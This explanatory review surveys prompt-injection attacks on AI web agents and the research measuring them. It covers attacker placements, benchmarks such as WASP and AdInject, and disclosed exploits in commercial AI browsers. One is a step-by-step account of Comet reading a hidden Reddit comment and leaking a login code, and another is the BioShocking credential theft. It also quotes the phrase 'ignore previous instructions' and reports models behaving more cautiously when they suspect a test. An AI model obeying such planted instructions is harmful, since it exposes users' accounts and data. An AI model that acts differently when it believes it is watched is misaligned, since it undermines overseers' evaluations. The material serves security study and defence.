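When people supervised an agent, they avoided more dark patterns than when they worked alone but noticed fewer, reporting none in 66% of tasks compared with 59%. Many watched only the item or tab the agent had chosen. Supervisors often stopped the agent because it did something unexpected, such as skipping the terms and conditions, without recognizing the manipulation. A supervisor could likewise stop a prompt injection without seeing the planted text, but only if the agent's behaviour looked wrong before the attack succeeded.

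People also miss ordinary errors. In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' first study, participants and the agent together got the wrong answer in ten of twelve attempts to compare the prices of aquarium tickets and annual passes. In a pizza order, one participant believed a log that listed three items in the basket when there were only two. In a later study with 12 people, a new interface helped them find errors faster but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy, and those who missed an error became more confident that the agent was right. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervising coding agents ran tests and inspected results but failed to produce the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect.

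Asking for confirmation could make a supervisor pay attention at the right moment. Tang and colleagues' participants almost always examined an action when the agent explicitly asked about it. But *The Verifiable Action Card* (2026), drawing on earlier research into security warnings, notes that confirmations fail when people don't understand them, approve them out of habit or receive a misleading description of the decision. In the television example, the prompt "Send your phone number to this other website?" would give the user a chance to refuse, even if they had never seen the seller's sentence, while "Continue with this purchase?" would not help much.

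### Notices that people see but do not suspect

An attacker can also leave an injection in full view and conceal its purpose, as with AdaptiveVPI's session-expired notices. A supervisor can read the whole notice and still think the agent should click the button. Contrast ratios and image scores are irrelevant here because the notice is easy to see.

Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *The Obvious Invisible Threat*, tested an attack they call fine-print injection. Before a user could finish a task, such as booking a flight, a privacy policy popped up with malicious commands among its ordinary legal language. The policy also gave plausible reasons, such as verifying the user's identity, for collecting information the task did not need.

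In the study, 39 people did the tasks themselves, with fictional identities and instructions to avoid privacy violations. All but one accepted the policy. The paper's table implies that 35 of the 39 also entered information that the task didn't need, although the table and text give inconsistent results for people's responses to two of the other attacks. On the same pages, the attack succeeded in 74% of runs with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 18% with Operator, which often stopped to ask the user.

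Chen and colleagues conclude that human oversight may not reliably prevent such attacks. They infer this from how people behave on their own, since their participants were not supervising an agent. The inference is reasonable for privacy policies, because someone who doesn't read them when using a site is unlikely to read them when an agent uses it for them.

Sign-in requests may be just as hard to question. In Tang and colleagues' study, people working alone avoided unnecessary registration in 40% of cases, while people supervising an agent did so in 25%. One participant explained that some websites require an account before anyone can post. A supervisor who expects this would probably let an agent click a fake sign-in notice.

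## Which placements a real attacker can achieve

A fake session-expired notice can only fool an agent if the attacker can get it onto the page. Someone selling a television on a shopping site can write whatever the site accepts in the description, but the site's own code draws the notices, menus and basket button. Many published attacks require more control over the page than a seller has, so an attack with a high success rate may be one that few people could carry out.

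*Prismata* (Villa and Tan, 2026), a defence that restricts what a web agent can read and click, sorts a page's content by who controls it: the site's developers, its users, businesses it hosts (such as marketplace sellers), and outside parties such as advertisers. We can sort attackers the same way if we add people who send messages and people who break into a site.

### What each attacker controls

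Someone who runs a website can put anything on it, including hidden text, images, scripts and overlays that cover the page, without review by a shop or forum. Chrome warns people about pages with malware, according to Google's *Building a Better World Wide Web* (2019), but a sentence addressed to an AI agent is not malware. The attacker's main problem is getting the agent to visit. Browsers also stop pages on one domain from reading data on another, according to Google's *Studio iframe solution*, so the attacker would still need the agent's help to reach the user's email.

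A commenter or marketplace seller writes on a page that belongs to someone else. They can add visible text, often images, and hidden text if the site permits enough formatting. Well-run sites sanitize user submissions by removing or disabling any code in them, which prevents scripts and, on most sites, overlays. Sanitizing doesn't stop injected instructions because, as Villa and Tan point out, a sanitizer can't distinguish instructions from data.

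Their survey of real pages suggests that outsiders can rarely add anything an agent could click. Language models labelled 90,408 pieces of content from users, hosted businesses and outside parties on 5,664 saved pages. Only 1,086 (1.2%) contained a link, button, form field or similar element. An injection in most of these places would have to rely on text alone.

An advertiser buys a rectangle on other people's pages and fills it with text, images and a link. Some formats also run scripts, and the frame around the ad determines what those scripts can reach. Google's *Understanding SafeFrame and managing your settings* describes a frame that the browser treats as a separate site. Code inside it can't read or change the surrounding page, send the visitor elsewhere without a click, or display anything outside its borders. The frame also blocks ads that expand or cover the whole page.

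Some ads run outside such a frame. Google's system for selling ad space turns SafeFrame on by default for many ad types, but publishers can turn it off, for example to sell ads that take over the page. One default setting turns it off for publishers who already run much of their other advertising without it. Google warns that ads outside the frame can try to steal passwords or rewrite the page. Some third-party advertising code also bypasses the protection, according to Google's *Prevent malware in ad content*.

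Rules about ad formats are a separate obstacle for attackers. Google's *Introduction to the Ad Experience Report* describes a tool that flags formats people find highly annoying, and Digiday's *How publishers are preparing for Google’s ad-blocking version of Chrome* names pop-ups among them. In 2018 Chrome began filtering ads on North American and European sites that repeatedly broke industry standards on such formats. But the standards only cover annoyance, so an unobtrusive banner containing an instruction for AI agents could comply.

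Anyone who knows the user's address can send them an email, and nobody has to approve the wording, although a spam filter may block the message. Emails can contain images and formatted text, including hidden text. Many newsletters include a hidden line that appears only in the inbox preview. Email programs generally don't run scripts, and a message stays in its own part of the window, so the sender can't cover the rest of the screen. Chat services usually allow less formatting than email.

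Finally, someone who breaks into a site, or into a company whose scripts the site loads, can add anything the owner could. A content security policy limits where a page may load scripts from, but it can't stop malicious code from an approved supplier. EIA assumes this kind of access, which is hard to get and valuable even when no agent is involved. Villa and Tan leave such break-ins out of their threat model because they are conventional web attacks.

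### The dispute over pop-ups

RedTeamCUA and VPI-Bench both claim to model realistic attackers, but they disagree about what such an attacker can do. In RedTeamCUA, Liao, Jones and colleagues call it unrealistic to assume an attacker has full access to a webpage, because platforms control their own design and who can change it. The earlier work they criticize includes EIA, which has the same first author. Liao and colleagues also rule out pop-ups and allow injections only where users can type. They planted some injections by editing the sites' databases directly, but only where an ordinary user could have written the same text.

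Cao and colleagues argue that the attacks in VPI-Bench don't require breaking into a site, because attackers control legitimate content such as their own Amazon shop pages and the emails they send. This is true of the 69 cases, out of 306, that use emails and chat messages. The other 237 use pop-ups on Amazon, Booking.com and BBC News, and controlling a shop page doesn't explain how an attacker would place a pop-up. An Amazon seller controls a listing's title, description and photos, but Amazon generates the rest of the page.

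The BBC cases are the hardest to defend as realistic. Readers can't set up shop pages on a news site, so the pop-up would have to come from the BBC, an advertiser or someone who had tampered with the site's code. Cao and colleagues describe their pop-ups as advertisements, which is the most plausible route. But an ad in an isolating frame couldn't cover the article, so the attacker would need a publisher that sells page-covering formats and an ad platform that accepts the wording. Cao and colleagues say pop-ups are uncommon on the BBC and suggest this is one reason the computer-use agents they tested were more cautious there.

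The objection doesn't affect VPI-Bench's headline 51% attack success rate against computer-use agents, because on Messenger the attacker only has to send a message. But the headline 100% rate against browser-use agents depends on pop-ups. With emails and chat messages alone, the highest success rate against a browser-use agent was 76.7%.

RedTeamCUA's rule is too strict in other respects. It allows only text, which excludes the photos that sellers upload, and MIRAGE's attacker needs to control only a photo. Pop-ups are also realistic on the attacker's own site, and possible on sites that sell page-covering ads. *MUZZLE*, which presents a system that attacks web agents automatically, criticizes existing evaluations more broadly for relying on injection points that researchers chose by hand.

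### Injections in posts and comments

In *WASP*, Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) gave the attacker only an ordinary account on copies of Reddit and GitLab, a site for managing software projects. The attacker could write posts, comments and GitLab issues (reports about a project), but couldn't change the layout, create pop-ups or edit other people's comments.

The 21 attacker goals include deleting the user's project, gaining access to their code and changing the email address on their account. Combining the 21 goals with two user tasks per site and two kinds of injection gives 84 cases. A language model judged whether the agent had started on the attacker's task, and fixed rules checked whether the attacker's goal had been achieved at the end. The table gives both rates, in percent, for tests with no added warning in the system prompt.

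| Model and observation channel | Started | Finished |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, accessibility tree | 34.5 | 2.4 |
| GPT-4o, tree and numbered labels | 42.9 | 3.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5, screenshot | 58.3 | 6.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, screenshot | 53.6 | 3.6 |
| OpenAI o1, accessibility tree | 85.7 | 16.7 |

Evtimov and colleagues call the gap "security through incompetence". When they read GPT-4o's runs, they found it often took a first step towards the attacker's goal and then clicked on something irrelevant or went back to the user's task. Even without an attack, the Sonnet 3.5 agent completed only 2% of a set of ordinary tasks on the two sites. OpenAI o1 did best on those tasks, at 21%, and also completed the most attacks.

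Later models no longer offer this kind of protection, but they also begin carrying out fewer attacks. Villa and Tan ran 42 WASP attacks on an agent using GPT-5.4 mini, without their defence. Only one attack diverted the agent, which then completed the attacker's task. One diversion is too few to estimate a completion rate, but the low number of diversions is encouraging.

One kind of WASP injection states the whole request in the post. The other puts the request in a link's URL, in a part that web servers ignore. The link opens a genuine page on the same site, such as the user's account settings, and the agent can then read the request in that page's URL. An attacker who can only post a link can therefore show the agent text on a page they can't edit.

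Claude Sonnet 3.7 started the attacker's task in 81.0% of the link cases but never finished it. In the plain-text cases, it started the task in 26.2% and finished it in 7.1%. Evtimov and colleagues suggest that a long address may not be fully visible in a screenshot, so the agent follows the link without learning what the attacker wants.

The main results also assume that the attacker knows the user's request. In a test with a defensive system prompt, replacing wording tailored to that request with a generic version lowered Sonnet 3.7's starting rate from 50.0% to 32.1% and its finishing rate from 3.6% to zero.

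### Injections in advertisements

*AdInject* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack for someone who can only buy ads. The attacker supplies static text, images and a link, but can't run scripts and knows nothing about the user's request or the agent. The attack succeeds if the agent clicks the ad, because the attacker controls the page that opens.

The ad claims to be blocking content the agent needs and offers a close button that is actually the ad's link. On 72 VisualWebArena tasks, GPT-4o's click rate ranged from 73.2% to 94.0% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 37.9% to 66.7%, depending on the observation channel. Neither model ever clicked an ordinary coffee ad or an ad that told the agent to disregard its previous instructions, so the false claim about the task was what led them to click.

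The attacker can improve the ad without knowing the user's request. Wang and colleagues had a model look at a site's home page, guess what visitors might want, and rewrite the ad to match. When Claude received only the accessibility tree, this raised its click rate from 37.9% to 63.9%. GPT-4o's click rate stayed above 92% with general warnings to ignore ads, but fell to 56.9% when a specific warning about the close button was added to the user's request.

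The default ad is a pop-up covering about 8% of the screen, the sort of format that ad standards discourage. But the attack also succeeded 77.3% of the time as a banner and 81.0% of the time in a sidebar, although pages without a sidebar showed the pop-up instead. Halving the pop-up's size reduced the success rate more, from 94.0% to 38.0%.

The evidence is weakest on how a real attacker would get content onto the page. Wang and colleagues used a mock ad server that ran a script in every page the browser opened and wrote the ad directly into the page. The ad was therefore not isolated in a frame, and its text reached the accessibility tree with the rest of the page. A framed ad would still appear in screenshots, but its text might not reach the tree, depending on the harness.

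The ad also never had to get past a platform's reviewers, who might well reject a link disguised as a close button. Wang and colleagues argue, citing earlier research on malicious advertising, that companies' commercial interests make review relatively lenient. AdInject is good evidence of how these older models responded to such an ad, but it doesn't show how many such ads platforms would publish.

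### Injections found on real websites

In an April 2026 study, Khodayari and colleagues looked for injections that people had already put on public websites. They searched about half of the October 2025 collection of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. That half covered 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites). They looked for 3,963 phrases, such as variations on "ignore previous instructions", then reviewed similar matches in groups and unresolved ones individually to remove tutorials and articles about prompt injection.

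The researchers found 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages in Common Crawl, or about eight pages in every million. Adding results from Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected servers, brought the total to 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages. The added results can't be used to estimate prevalence because the researchers retrieved only pages that matched their search phrases.

In the Common Crawl data, site operators added 80.6% of the injections to their own sites. Another 17.6% were in contributions such as job postings, and only 1.8% were in comments and other user interactions, the kind of placement that WASP tests.

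The table shows where all 15,387 injections were.

| Location | Injections |
|---|---|
| HTTP headers | 7,887 |
| HTML elements | 4,608 |
| Structured data, mostly for search engines | 1,996 |
| Comments in the code | 675 |
| Page metadata | 221 |

Khodayari and colleagues classify about 87% as invisible. Most of these are in locations that browsers don't display. In January 2026, the researchers opened the live pages for the 4,608 in HTML elements and found 2,703 hidden and 236 visible. Nearly all the rest were no longer there.

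The most common hiding techniques were low contrast (2,397 cases), covering the text with another element (1,860) and placing it outside the visible part of the window (1,802). Many injections combined several techniques. Fully transparent text, which EIA relied on, occurred only 20 times.

The study's definition of "hidden" is broad. It includes text with a contrast ratio below 4.5 to 1, much of which people can read, and text outside the viewport, some of which a visitor might be able to scroll to. But even without counting any of the HTML elements, 70% of the injections would be invisible.

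Few of the injections sought the kinds of harm that the experiments test. Some had more than one purpose:

- 8,894 tried to disrupt AI systems, mostly by making them produce useless output such as random numbers.
- 4,093 tried to stop AI systems from reusing personal information or copyrighted material.
- 3,096 tried to expose bots, for example by asking any AI that filled in a form to include a particular word.
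- 1,521 tried to promote a product, source or job candidate, or to force a good review.
- 13 tried to extract secrets or a system prompt.

Another 2,632 told the AI to ignore its instructions without revealing a clear purpose.

These counts are a poor guide to what an attacker could do. HTTP headers are the most common location partly because a site's owner can add one to many pages at once, but a commenter or seller can't add one. Emails and private chats are among the easiest placements to get, but a crawl of public pages can't include them. Common Crawl also doesn't run scripts, so it misses most advertising, and it would miss pages served only to agents. The phrase search couldn't find instructions inside images and would miss many in languages other than English.

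Prevalence doesn't measure harm either. In the study's summarization test, models followed the planted instruction in 81 of 5,200 runs (1.6%), and a spoiled summary is usually a minor problem. One malicious comment on a popular installation guide could do more damage than thousands of injected requests for random numbers if it reached agents that can run commands on their users' computers. The mix of harmless and malicious injections may also be changing. Khodayari and colleagues cite a Google analysis that found a 32% increase in malicious injections between November 2025 and February 2026.

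### Placements graded by access

The table shows how hard each placement is for an attacker to get. All of the placements allow visible text. The entries apply to sites that sanitize what users submit.

| Placement | Access needed | Hidden text | Images | Overlays | Scripts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email or chat message | Low: a way to contact the user | Often in email, rarely in chat | Usually | No | No |
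| Comment or post | Low: an ordinary account | If the site permits enough formatting | On some sites | No | No |
| Marketplace listing | Low to moderate: a seller's account | If the shop permits enough formatting | Yes | No | No |
| Attacker's own site | Low to set up, but the agent has to visit | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ad in an isolating frame | Moderate: payment and the platform's approval | In some formats | Yes | No | In some formats, and only inside the frame |
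| Ad outside an isolating frame | High: also a publisher that permits it | Yes, if the ad can run scripts | Yes | Yes, if the ad can run scripts | In some formats |
| Compromised page or third-party script | Very high: a break-in or an insider | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

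## Replica sites compared with the live web

Most of the attack success rates (ASRs) so far come from imitation websites, which researchers can reset after every run and attack without endangering anyone. Many experiments also use research agents rather than commercial products. Results could differ on a real site or with a commercial agent. A test can be "live" because it uses a real site, a commercial agent, or both.

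### Types of test environment

The simplest test page is a screenshot of a web page. In VPI-Bench, Cao and colleagues placed pop-ups over screenshots of shop and news pages. For AdaptiveVPI, Zhang and colleagues reused three of those screenshots and took screenshots of seven more home pages.

A saved copy keeps the page's code as well as its appearance. *LoginTrap* (2026), which tests fake login pages, clones pages from real sites into a local environment. Its software needs fallback methods for pages that are built by scripts or partly inaccessible.

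A working replica is a functioning website that researchers run themselves. WebArena, a widely used set of replicas, includes a shop called OneStopMarket where an agent can search, pay and manage orders. In *Who Pays the Price?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) planted injections in its reviews, ratings and seller details. The ASR ranged from 41.67% to 68.59% across four combinations of agent and model. The paper's subtitle refers to "real-world web agents" because the agents are real, although they were tested on a replica site. Liao and colleagues also used working replicas for RedTeamCUA.

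Some replicas are deliberately different from the original site. *WebPageBench* (2026) removes brand names and uses page names such as `bench_hotel_search` so that models can't rely on what they remember about a famous site.

Live sites are harder to control than replicas. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) notes that WorkArena, a benchmark on the real business platform ServiceNow, cannot restore exactly the same starting state for every run.

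| Feature | Screenshot with a pop-up | Working replica | Live site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web address | Local or invented | Usually local or invented | Real |
| Logins | Only on the attacker's page | Test accounts | Real accounts, sometimes with extra checks |
| Sanitizing of user submissions | None | Depends on the replica's software | The site's own rules |
| Advertisements | Whatever the screenshot shows | Whatever researchers add | Real ones |
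| Browser warnings | Unlikely | Unlikely | Possible |
| Changing content | None | Mostly the agent's own changes | Frequent |

### How the differences could affect attack rates

An agent that checks addresses might notice that a sign-in page is not on the shop's server. If a replica gives both the shop and the attacker made-up addresses, this clue is weaker, which could raise the attack success rate. But an "Amazon" page at a strange address could also make the agent suspicious from the start, which would lower the rate. Both effects are conjecture.

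A real site's login page can stop an attack even after the agent has accepted the injected instructions, as in Saban's tests with emails and chat messages. But a user's own browser may already be signed in, in which case the login page would offer no protection.

Replicas may also accept injections that a real site would block. *DoomArena* (2025) models an attacker who buys banner ads and hides instructions in their alt text or `aria-label`s. It tests these ads on WebArena's replicas, where no ad platform reviews them. The lack of sanitizing and ad review probably raises the attack success rate. The lack of browser warnings could raise it too, but perhaps not by much, since a new phishing site may not be on any blocklist yet. The size of these effects is also conjecture.

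When Kara, Faisal and Nath added network failures, server errors and site changes to three benchmarks in *WAREX*, agents completed far fewer of their users' tasks. These problems would probably make attacks with many steps fail more often too, but the study measured ordinary tasks. Errors could also help an attacker who predicts them, as in SIR.

### Whether models recognize a test

A model that suspects a test may behave more carefully than it would for a real user. In *WARP*, Li, Chew and colleagues examined 4,608 runs by six frontier models on four injection benchmarks, including DoomArena and WASP. When asked what a run was for, the models classified more than half of the runs on every benchmark as evaluations. On three of the four, models also said without being asked that the run might be an evaluation.

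The question may have encouraged that answer, and a run with an obvious attack looks like a test on any site. The study's experiment is better evidence. Telling the models that they were in an evaluation lowered the attack success rate on DoomArena by 10.9 percentage points, while adding an unrelated message of the same length did not lower it. This shows that awareness of a test can affect the result, but the experiment did not measure how much the models' own suspicions had already lowered the rate.

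The researchers then built more realistic tasks on a WebArena replica, where the attack success rate was 80.7%, compared with 22.3% on DoomArena and 27.0% on WASP. Realism alone can't explain the difference, because they also designed the new attacks to be challenging and adaptive.

Agents outside browsers also sometimes suspect that they are being tested. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes an agent that worked out it was in a sandboxed evaluation, partly from what it knew about the institute's work. In *SayDo* (2026), a safety test for models that control robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of episodes where its reasoning suggested it suspected a test, and in 39% of the others. This is only a correlation, so the suspicion may not be what reduced the unsafe actions. In one episode, a model suspected a test and took the unsafe action anyway.

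### Attacks on a commercial agent on the live web

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Commercial LLM Agents Are Already Vulnerable to Simple Yet Dangerous Attacks*, used a commercial agent and real websites. They invented a luxury refrigerator, built a product website with a credit card form, and had Google index it. They then wrote Reddit posts instructing agents to continue on that website, which contained further instructions to fill in the form.

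The main target was Anthropic's Computer Use, released in October 2024. The researchers put personal details, such as a card number and an address, in its system prompt. Two other attacks also started from Reddit posts but led to different malicious pages.

| What the attacker wanted | Where the trial began | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Card number and address | Reddit post | 10 of 10 |
| Card number and address | Attacker's website | 0 of 10 |
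| Download and run a file presented as a VPN | Reddit post | 10 of 10 |
| Email a parent asking for money or card details | Reddit post | 10 of 10 |

Li and colleagues conclude that the attack depends on the agent's trust in established platforms like Reddit. But the trials that began on the attacker's website also left out the post's instruction, which presented the visit as part of the user's request, so the comparison can't separate trust in Reddit from the effect of that wording. The simplest posts, with no images and little explanation, worked best.

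The rates apply to an agent that has already reached the post. The researchers checked that the attack could work from the initial search, but didn't report how often an agent would find the post. Ten successes in ten trials are compatible with a true rate as low as 69%. Every trial of the card attack also used the same post.

They had also attacked MultiOn, another commercial agent, but it went offline before they could record success rates.

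The study is strong evidence that an early commercial agent was vulnerable on the real web. The researchers didn't run the attacks on a replica, so the study doesn't show whether the rates would have been the same there.

### The same attack in two settings

Zendel, Levy and colleagues (2026) come closer to that comparison in *Voluntary Servitude*, where they tried to make AI systems recommend a fictitious travel company. They planted an instruction among reviews in one attack and false safety complaints about competitors in the other. The second attack contained no instruction, so it isn't prompt injection in the strict sense.

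In the laboratory, the researchers gave models a page of reviews as text. They then put a review page on a domain they controlled and asked four commercial products to read it, 20 times per attack. The table shows the percentage of trials in which each product recommended the attacker's company.

| System | Planted instruction | False safety complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Models in the laboratory | 66.0 | 60.4 |
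| Microsoft Edge with Copilot | 20 | 100 |
| Perplexity's Comet | 0 | 60 |
| Brave's assistant | 100 | 100 |
| OpenAI's Codex browser | 0 | 20 |

The laboratory rates were similar, but across the four products the instruction averaged 30% and the complaint 70%. A laboratory test would have given the wrong impression of which attack was more dangerous to these products. But the products used their own prompts and software, so the live page may have contributed little to the difference.

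Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, tested the same agent, the open-source AI browser BrowserOS, on pages written by a language model and on saved copies of real pages. Their attack makes an agent copy private information from one site to another, for example from an email account to a post on X.

When BrowserOS ran on GPT-5.4 and the attack was on X, the attack success rate on the saved pages rose from 27% to 58% for email data and from 46% to 61% for insurance data, but fell from 55% to 40% for airline data. With GPT-5.4 mini, the same three rates changed by at most 7 points. More realistic pages therefore had no consistent effect, at least when they were static copies.

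The same study tested commercial browsers by hand on the synthetic pages. ChatGPT Atlas leaked the requested information in 99 of 150 runs, so commercial products don't always do well in such tests. In their own test environment, Wu and colleagues found lower attack success rates for commercial agents than for open-source harnesses. The overall rate for the harnesses was 32.55%, which also includes harmful requests from users and deceptive site designs.

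The clearest measurement of the difference between simulated and real results comes from software development. *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) tested 69 attacks on AI agents that review code on GitHub, running each in a real GitHub workflow and in three simulators. Of the 14 attacks that worked in the real workflow, the simulator AgentDojo missed ten (71.4%) and the other two missed all 14. AgentDojo also predicted success for eight of the 55 attacks that failed in the real workflow (14.5%).

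The simulators left out parts of the real system, so they missed some attacks that work and counted others that don't. One attack worked on the real system only because GitHub's software had stored an access credential in a file that didn't exist in the simulation. Real network restrictions blocked other attacks that had succeeded in simulation. Websites have different restrictions, so the percentages don't carry over to browser agents, but a replica site that leaves out parts of the live one can also miss real attacks.

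### Sites that show agents different content

A replica normally serves every visitor the same page, but a live site can show particular visitors different content at the same address, which is called cloaking. The site can recognize some AI services by the User-Agent, a line of text in each request that names the visitor's software, because they identify themselves there with names such as "ChatGPT-User".

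Chen, Chen and Karray (2026), in *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, built a system called PARALLAX to detect such cloaking. PARALLAX requests a page as Chrome and under 15 other identities within a minute or two, changing almost nothing except the User-Agent. It makes the Chrome request three times: at the start, at the end and at a random point between. The differences among the Chrome copies show how much the page changes by itself, and PARALLAX counts a difference between identities only if it is larger than that. In a test with planted changes, it found 97% of them.

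The table shows the results for 4,705 popular sites in October 2026, in percent.

| Declared identity | Refused | Received altered content |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome, repeated as a check | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Firefox | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| Unknown bot | 5.7 | 2.9 |
| Claude-User | 17.7 | 3.2 |
| ChatGPT-User | 21.2 | 4.6 |

Blocking was much more common than altered content, and many of the altered pages were shorter or different versions that the unknown bot also received. Only four sites added text that was addressed to AI systems and not sent to browsers. Two added documentation for coding agents, one added an introduction for AI readers, and one, a major news publisher, added a bank's sponsored copy. The sponsored copy could mislead users, who would not know their agent had read an advertisement. The paper reports no hidden attempt to steal data or take over an agent.

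A crawl with an ordinary browser can miss cloaking because the site recognizes the browser and sends it the version meant for people. A crawl that presents itself only as an agent can't show whether people get the same text. Most text aimed at AI is not cloaked, however. PARALLAX's search for typical phrases found such text on 77 sites, 76 of which also served it to browsers.

The study probably undercounts cloaking. It examined at most three pages per site, skipped login and shopping basket pages, and couldn't detect changes to images. It might also have missed obscure sites that criminals set up and cloak themselves, although it did check a smaller sample of less popular sites.

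Some sites also verify an agent's network address, which the researchers couldn't imitate. They used Anthropic's real page-fetching service to request 180 pages that their imitation of it had been denied, and it retrieved 77% of them. Many refusals therefore seem to be aimed at impostors, but a site could equally show its cloaked content only to verified agents.

These results apply to agents that declare themselves, and some AI browsers may not. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) reports that Amazon threatened legal action over Comet's failure to identify itself as an agent. A site that recognizes agents only by their declared names would treat such a browser like any other visitor.

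Blocking could make attack success rates lower on the live web than on replicas, because an agent can't read an injection on a page it is blocked from opening. Cloaking could make them higher by hiding the injection from users and moderators. Chen and colleagues didn't measure how blocking or cloaking affects attacks.

### Ethical limits on live tests

A live test can expose strangers to the attack, collect real people's data or send an agent's output to services that never agreed to take part. AISI warns that agents may include sensitive information in requests to outside services, whether because of an injection or through their own reasoning. Researchers have found several compromises:

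- **An invented topic.** Li, Zhou and colleagues chose an obscure fake product so that their posts would be findable without flooding busy pages. They saved nothing that agents typed into the card form.
- **A page of their own.** Zendel and colleagues put their false reviews on a domain they controlled, not on a real review site.
- **Test accounts.** *LivePI* (2026) ran the agent OpenClaw on a rented server with test accounts for Gmail and three chat services. It also had a real cryptocurrency wallet with a limited balance.
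- **Temporary projects.** Isbarov and colleagues created a new GitHub repository for each run and deleted it afterwards.
- **Limited requests.** PARALLAX contacts each site at most once every two seconds and never logs in or solves a challenge meant to block bots. Its developers also commit to notifying affected sites at least 90 days before releasing their data.

These precautions also make the tests less realistic. A search for an invented refrigerator returns no competing results, so an agent is much more likely to find the attacker's post than it would be for a popular product. A researcher's own page has no moderators to remove false reviews. To measure how often a malicious post on a busy site reaches people's agents, researchers would have to publish such a post where strangers' agents could act on it.

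## Exploits disclosed in commercial AI browsers and what vendors report

Since August 2025, security researchers have made most of the leading AI browsers leak data or misuse accounts. They usually planted malicious instructions where an ordinary attacker could, such as in a comment, an email or a website they controlled. Over the same period, Anthropic, which publishes more detailed measurements than its competitors, has reported low and falling attack success rates. Those rates are consistent with the researchers' results, because a demonstration needs only one successful attack.

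### Brave's reports on Comet and Fellou

In August 2025, Chaikin and Sahib described an attack on Comet, Perplexity's AI browser, in *Agentic Browser Security*. They work for Brave, which makes a competing browser, and found the problem while comparing Comet with an agent Brave was building for its own assistant.

They put the instructions in a Reddit comment behind a spoiler tag, which covers text until a reader clicks on it. The user opened the page and clicked Comet's button for summarizing it. Comet sent part of the page's text to its model without separating it from the user's request, so the model received the covered comment too. The agent then took these steps:

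1. It opened the user's Perplexity account page and copied their email address.
2. It started a login with that address, so Perplexity emailed the user a one-time password.
3. It opened Gmail, where the user was already signed in, and read the password.
4. It posted the address and the password as a reply to the Reddit comment.

An attacker who read the reply could take over the Perplexity account. The user did nothing after clicking the button.

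Anyone with a Reddit account could have posted that comment, and any reader of the thread could have uncovered its hidden text with one click. Chaikin and Sahib also list white text and HTML comments as ways to hide instructions on a site the attacker controls, but they needed neither for their demonstration.

Brave reported the problem on 25 July. Perplexity released a first fix two days later, but Brave found it incomplete. By 13 August the attack appeared to be blocked, and Brave published its report a week later. Further tests showed that Perplexity still hadn't fully solved the problem, so Brave reported it again.

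A second report, Chaikin and Sahib's *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*, followed on 21 October. Comet lets users take a screenshot of a page and ask about it, and the attack began when a user did so. The instructions were in an image, in faint light blue letters on a yellow background. According to a post of the same title by the software developer Simon Willison, the user in the demonstration asked who the author was, and the agent followed the planted instructions to look up the user's email address and send it to an outside site.

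Chaikin and Sahib suspect that Comet ran character-recognition software on the screenshot, though they couldn't check because Comet's code is not public. If they are right, the model received the faint instructions as plain text rather than as pixels, and plain text was the form of injection that models obeyed more often in the experiments with documents.

The same report describes an attack on Fellou, another AI browser, that used visible instructions on a page the attacker controlled. The user only asked Fellou to go to the page. Fellou sent the page's text to its model, and the agent then opened the user's Gmail, read the subject line of a recent email and sent it to the attacker's site.

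Fellou showed some resistance to hidden instructions, so hiding the text may have made the attack less likely to work. But Chaikin and Sahib give no success rates and don't explain why Fellou resisted. Its software might have filtered out hidden text before the model received it.

Brave told Fellou about the problem two months before publishing and told Perplexity about the screenshot injection 20 days before. Brave's timeline lists no reply or fix from either company. Brave also found an injection vulnerability in a third browser, Opera Neon, and delayed publishing the details at Opera's request.

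### BioShocking

In June 2026 the security company LayerX described BioShocking, an attack that used visible instructions. The attacker's page contained a puzzle game that rewarded wrong answers, such as 2 + 2 = 5, and the user asked the agent to play and win. The game's last step was to open another page and copy the contents of a text box. That page's address redirected to the user's work repository on GitHub, where the agent copied login credentials and gave them to the attacker.

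LayerX tried this attack on ChatGPT Atlas, Comet, Fellou, Genspark, Sigma and Anthropic's Claude extension for Chrome. All six disclosed the credentials without objection.

The game displayed every instruction, so the attack didn't need hidden ones. Only the redirect's destination was undisclosed, and a person watching would have seen GitHub open. However, the attack depended on an unusual request. Few people ask an agent to play an unfamiliar game while signed in to a work account, whereas asking for a summary of a Reddit thread is routine.

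The request also gave the agent a good reason to follow the page's instructions, because playing a game requires following its rules. But the agent wrongly treated permission to play as permission to copy credentials.

LayerX says the attack worked because the agents accepted the game as a fictional world where safety rules didn't apply. This is plausible, but LayerX reports no test in which the page asked for the credentials without the game, so the effect of the fiction is unknown. It also doesn't report how many times it ran the attack on each product.

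According to LayerX, OpenAI fixed the problem in Atlas, Anthropic's attempted patch failed, Perplexity closed the report without acting on it, and the other three companies never replied. LayerX sent its reports between October 2025 and January 2026, so the results are for older versions of the products than the publication date suggests.

LayerX recommends that agents ask before reading from a signed-in account, with a message such as "I'm about to copy data from your GitHub repository. Continue?" LayerX sells browser security, as its follow-up post *New BioShocking attack manipulates AI browser into data theft* (2026) shows, so it has a commercial interest in the subject.

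### What seven AI browsers read from a page

In *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) tested what commercial agents read instead of looking for one working attack. The two University of Washington researchers built test pages and questioned seven products about them in January and February 2026. They tested Atlas with and without its agent mode, which lets it operate pages.

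| Product | Read an embedded frame from another site | Read hidden elements | Read a masked password | Typed text because the page said to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Atlas, agent mode | Yes | Yes | Yes, when logged in | Yes |
| ChatGPT Atlas | No | Yes | No | Yes, with permission |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | No | No | No |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | No | No | No |
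| Brave Leo | No | No | No | No |
| Edge with Copilot | No | No | No | No |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No | No |

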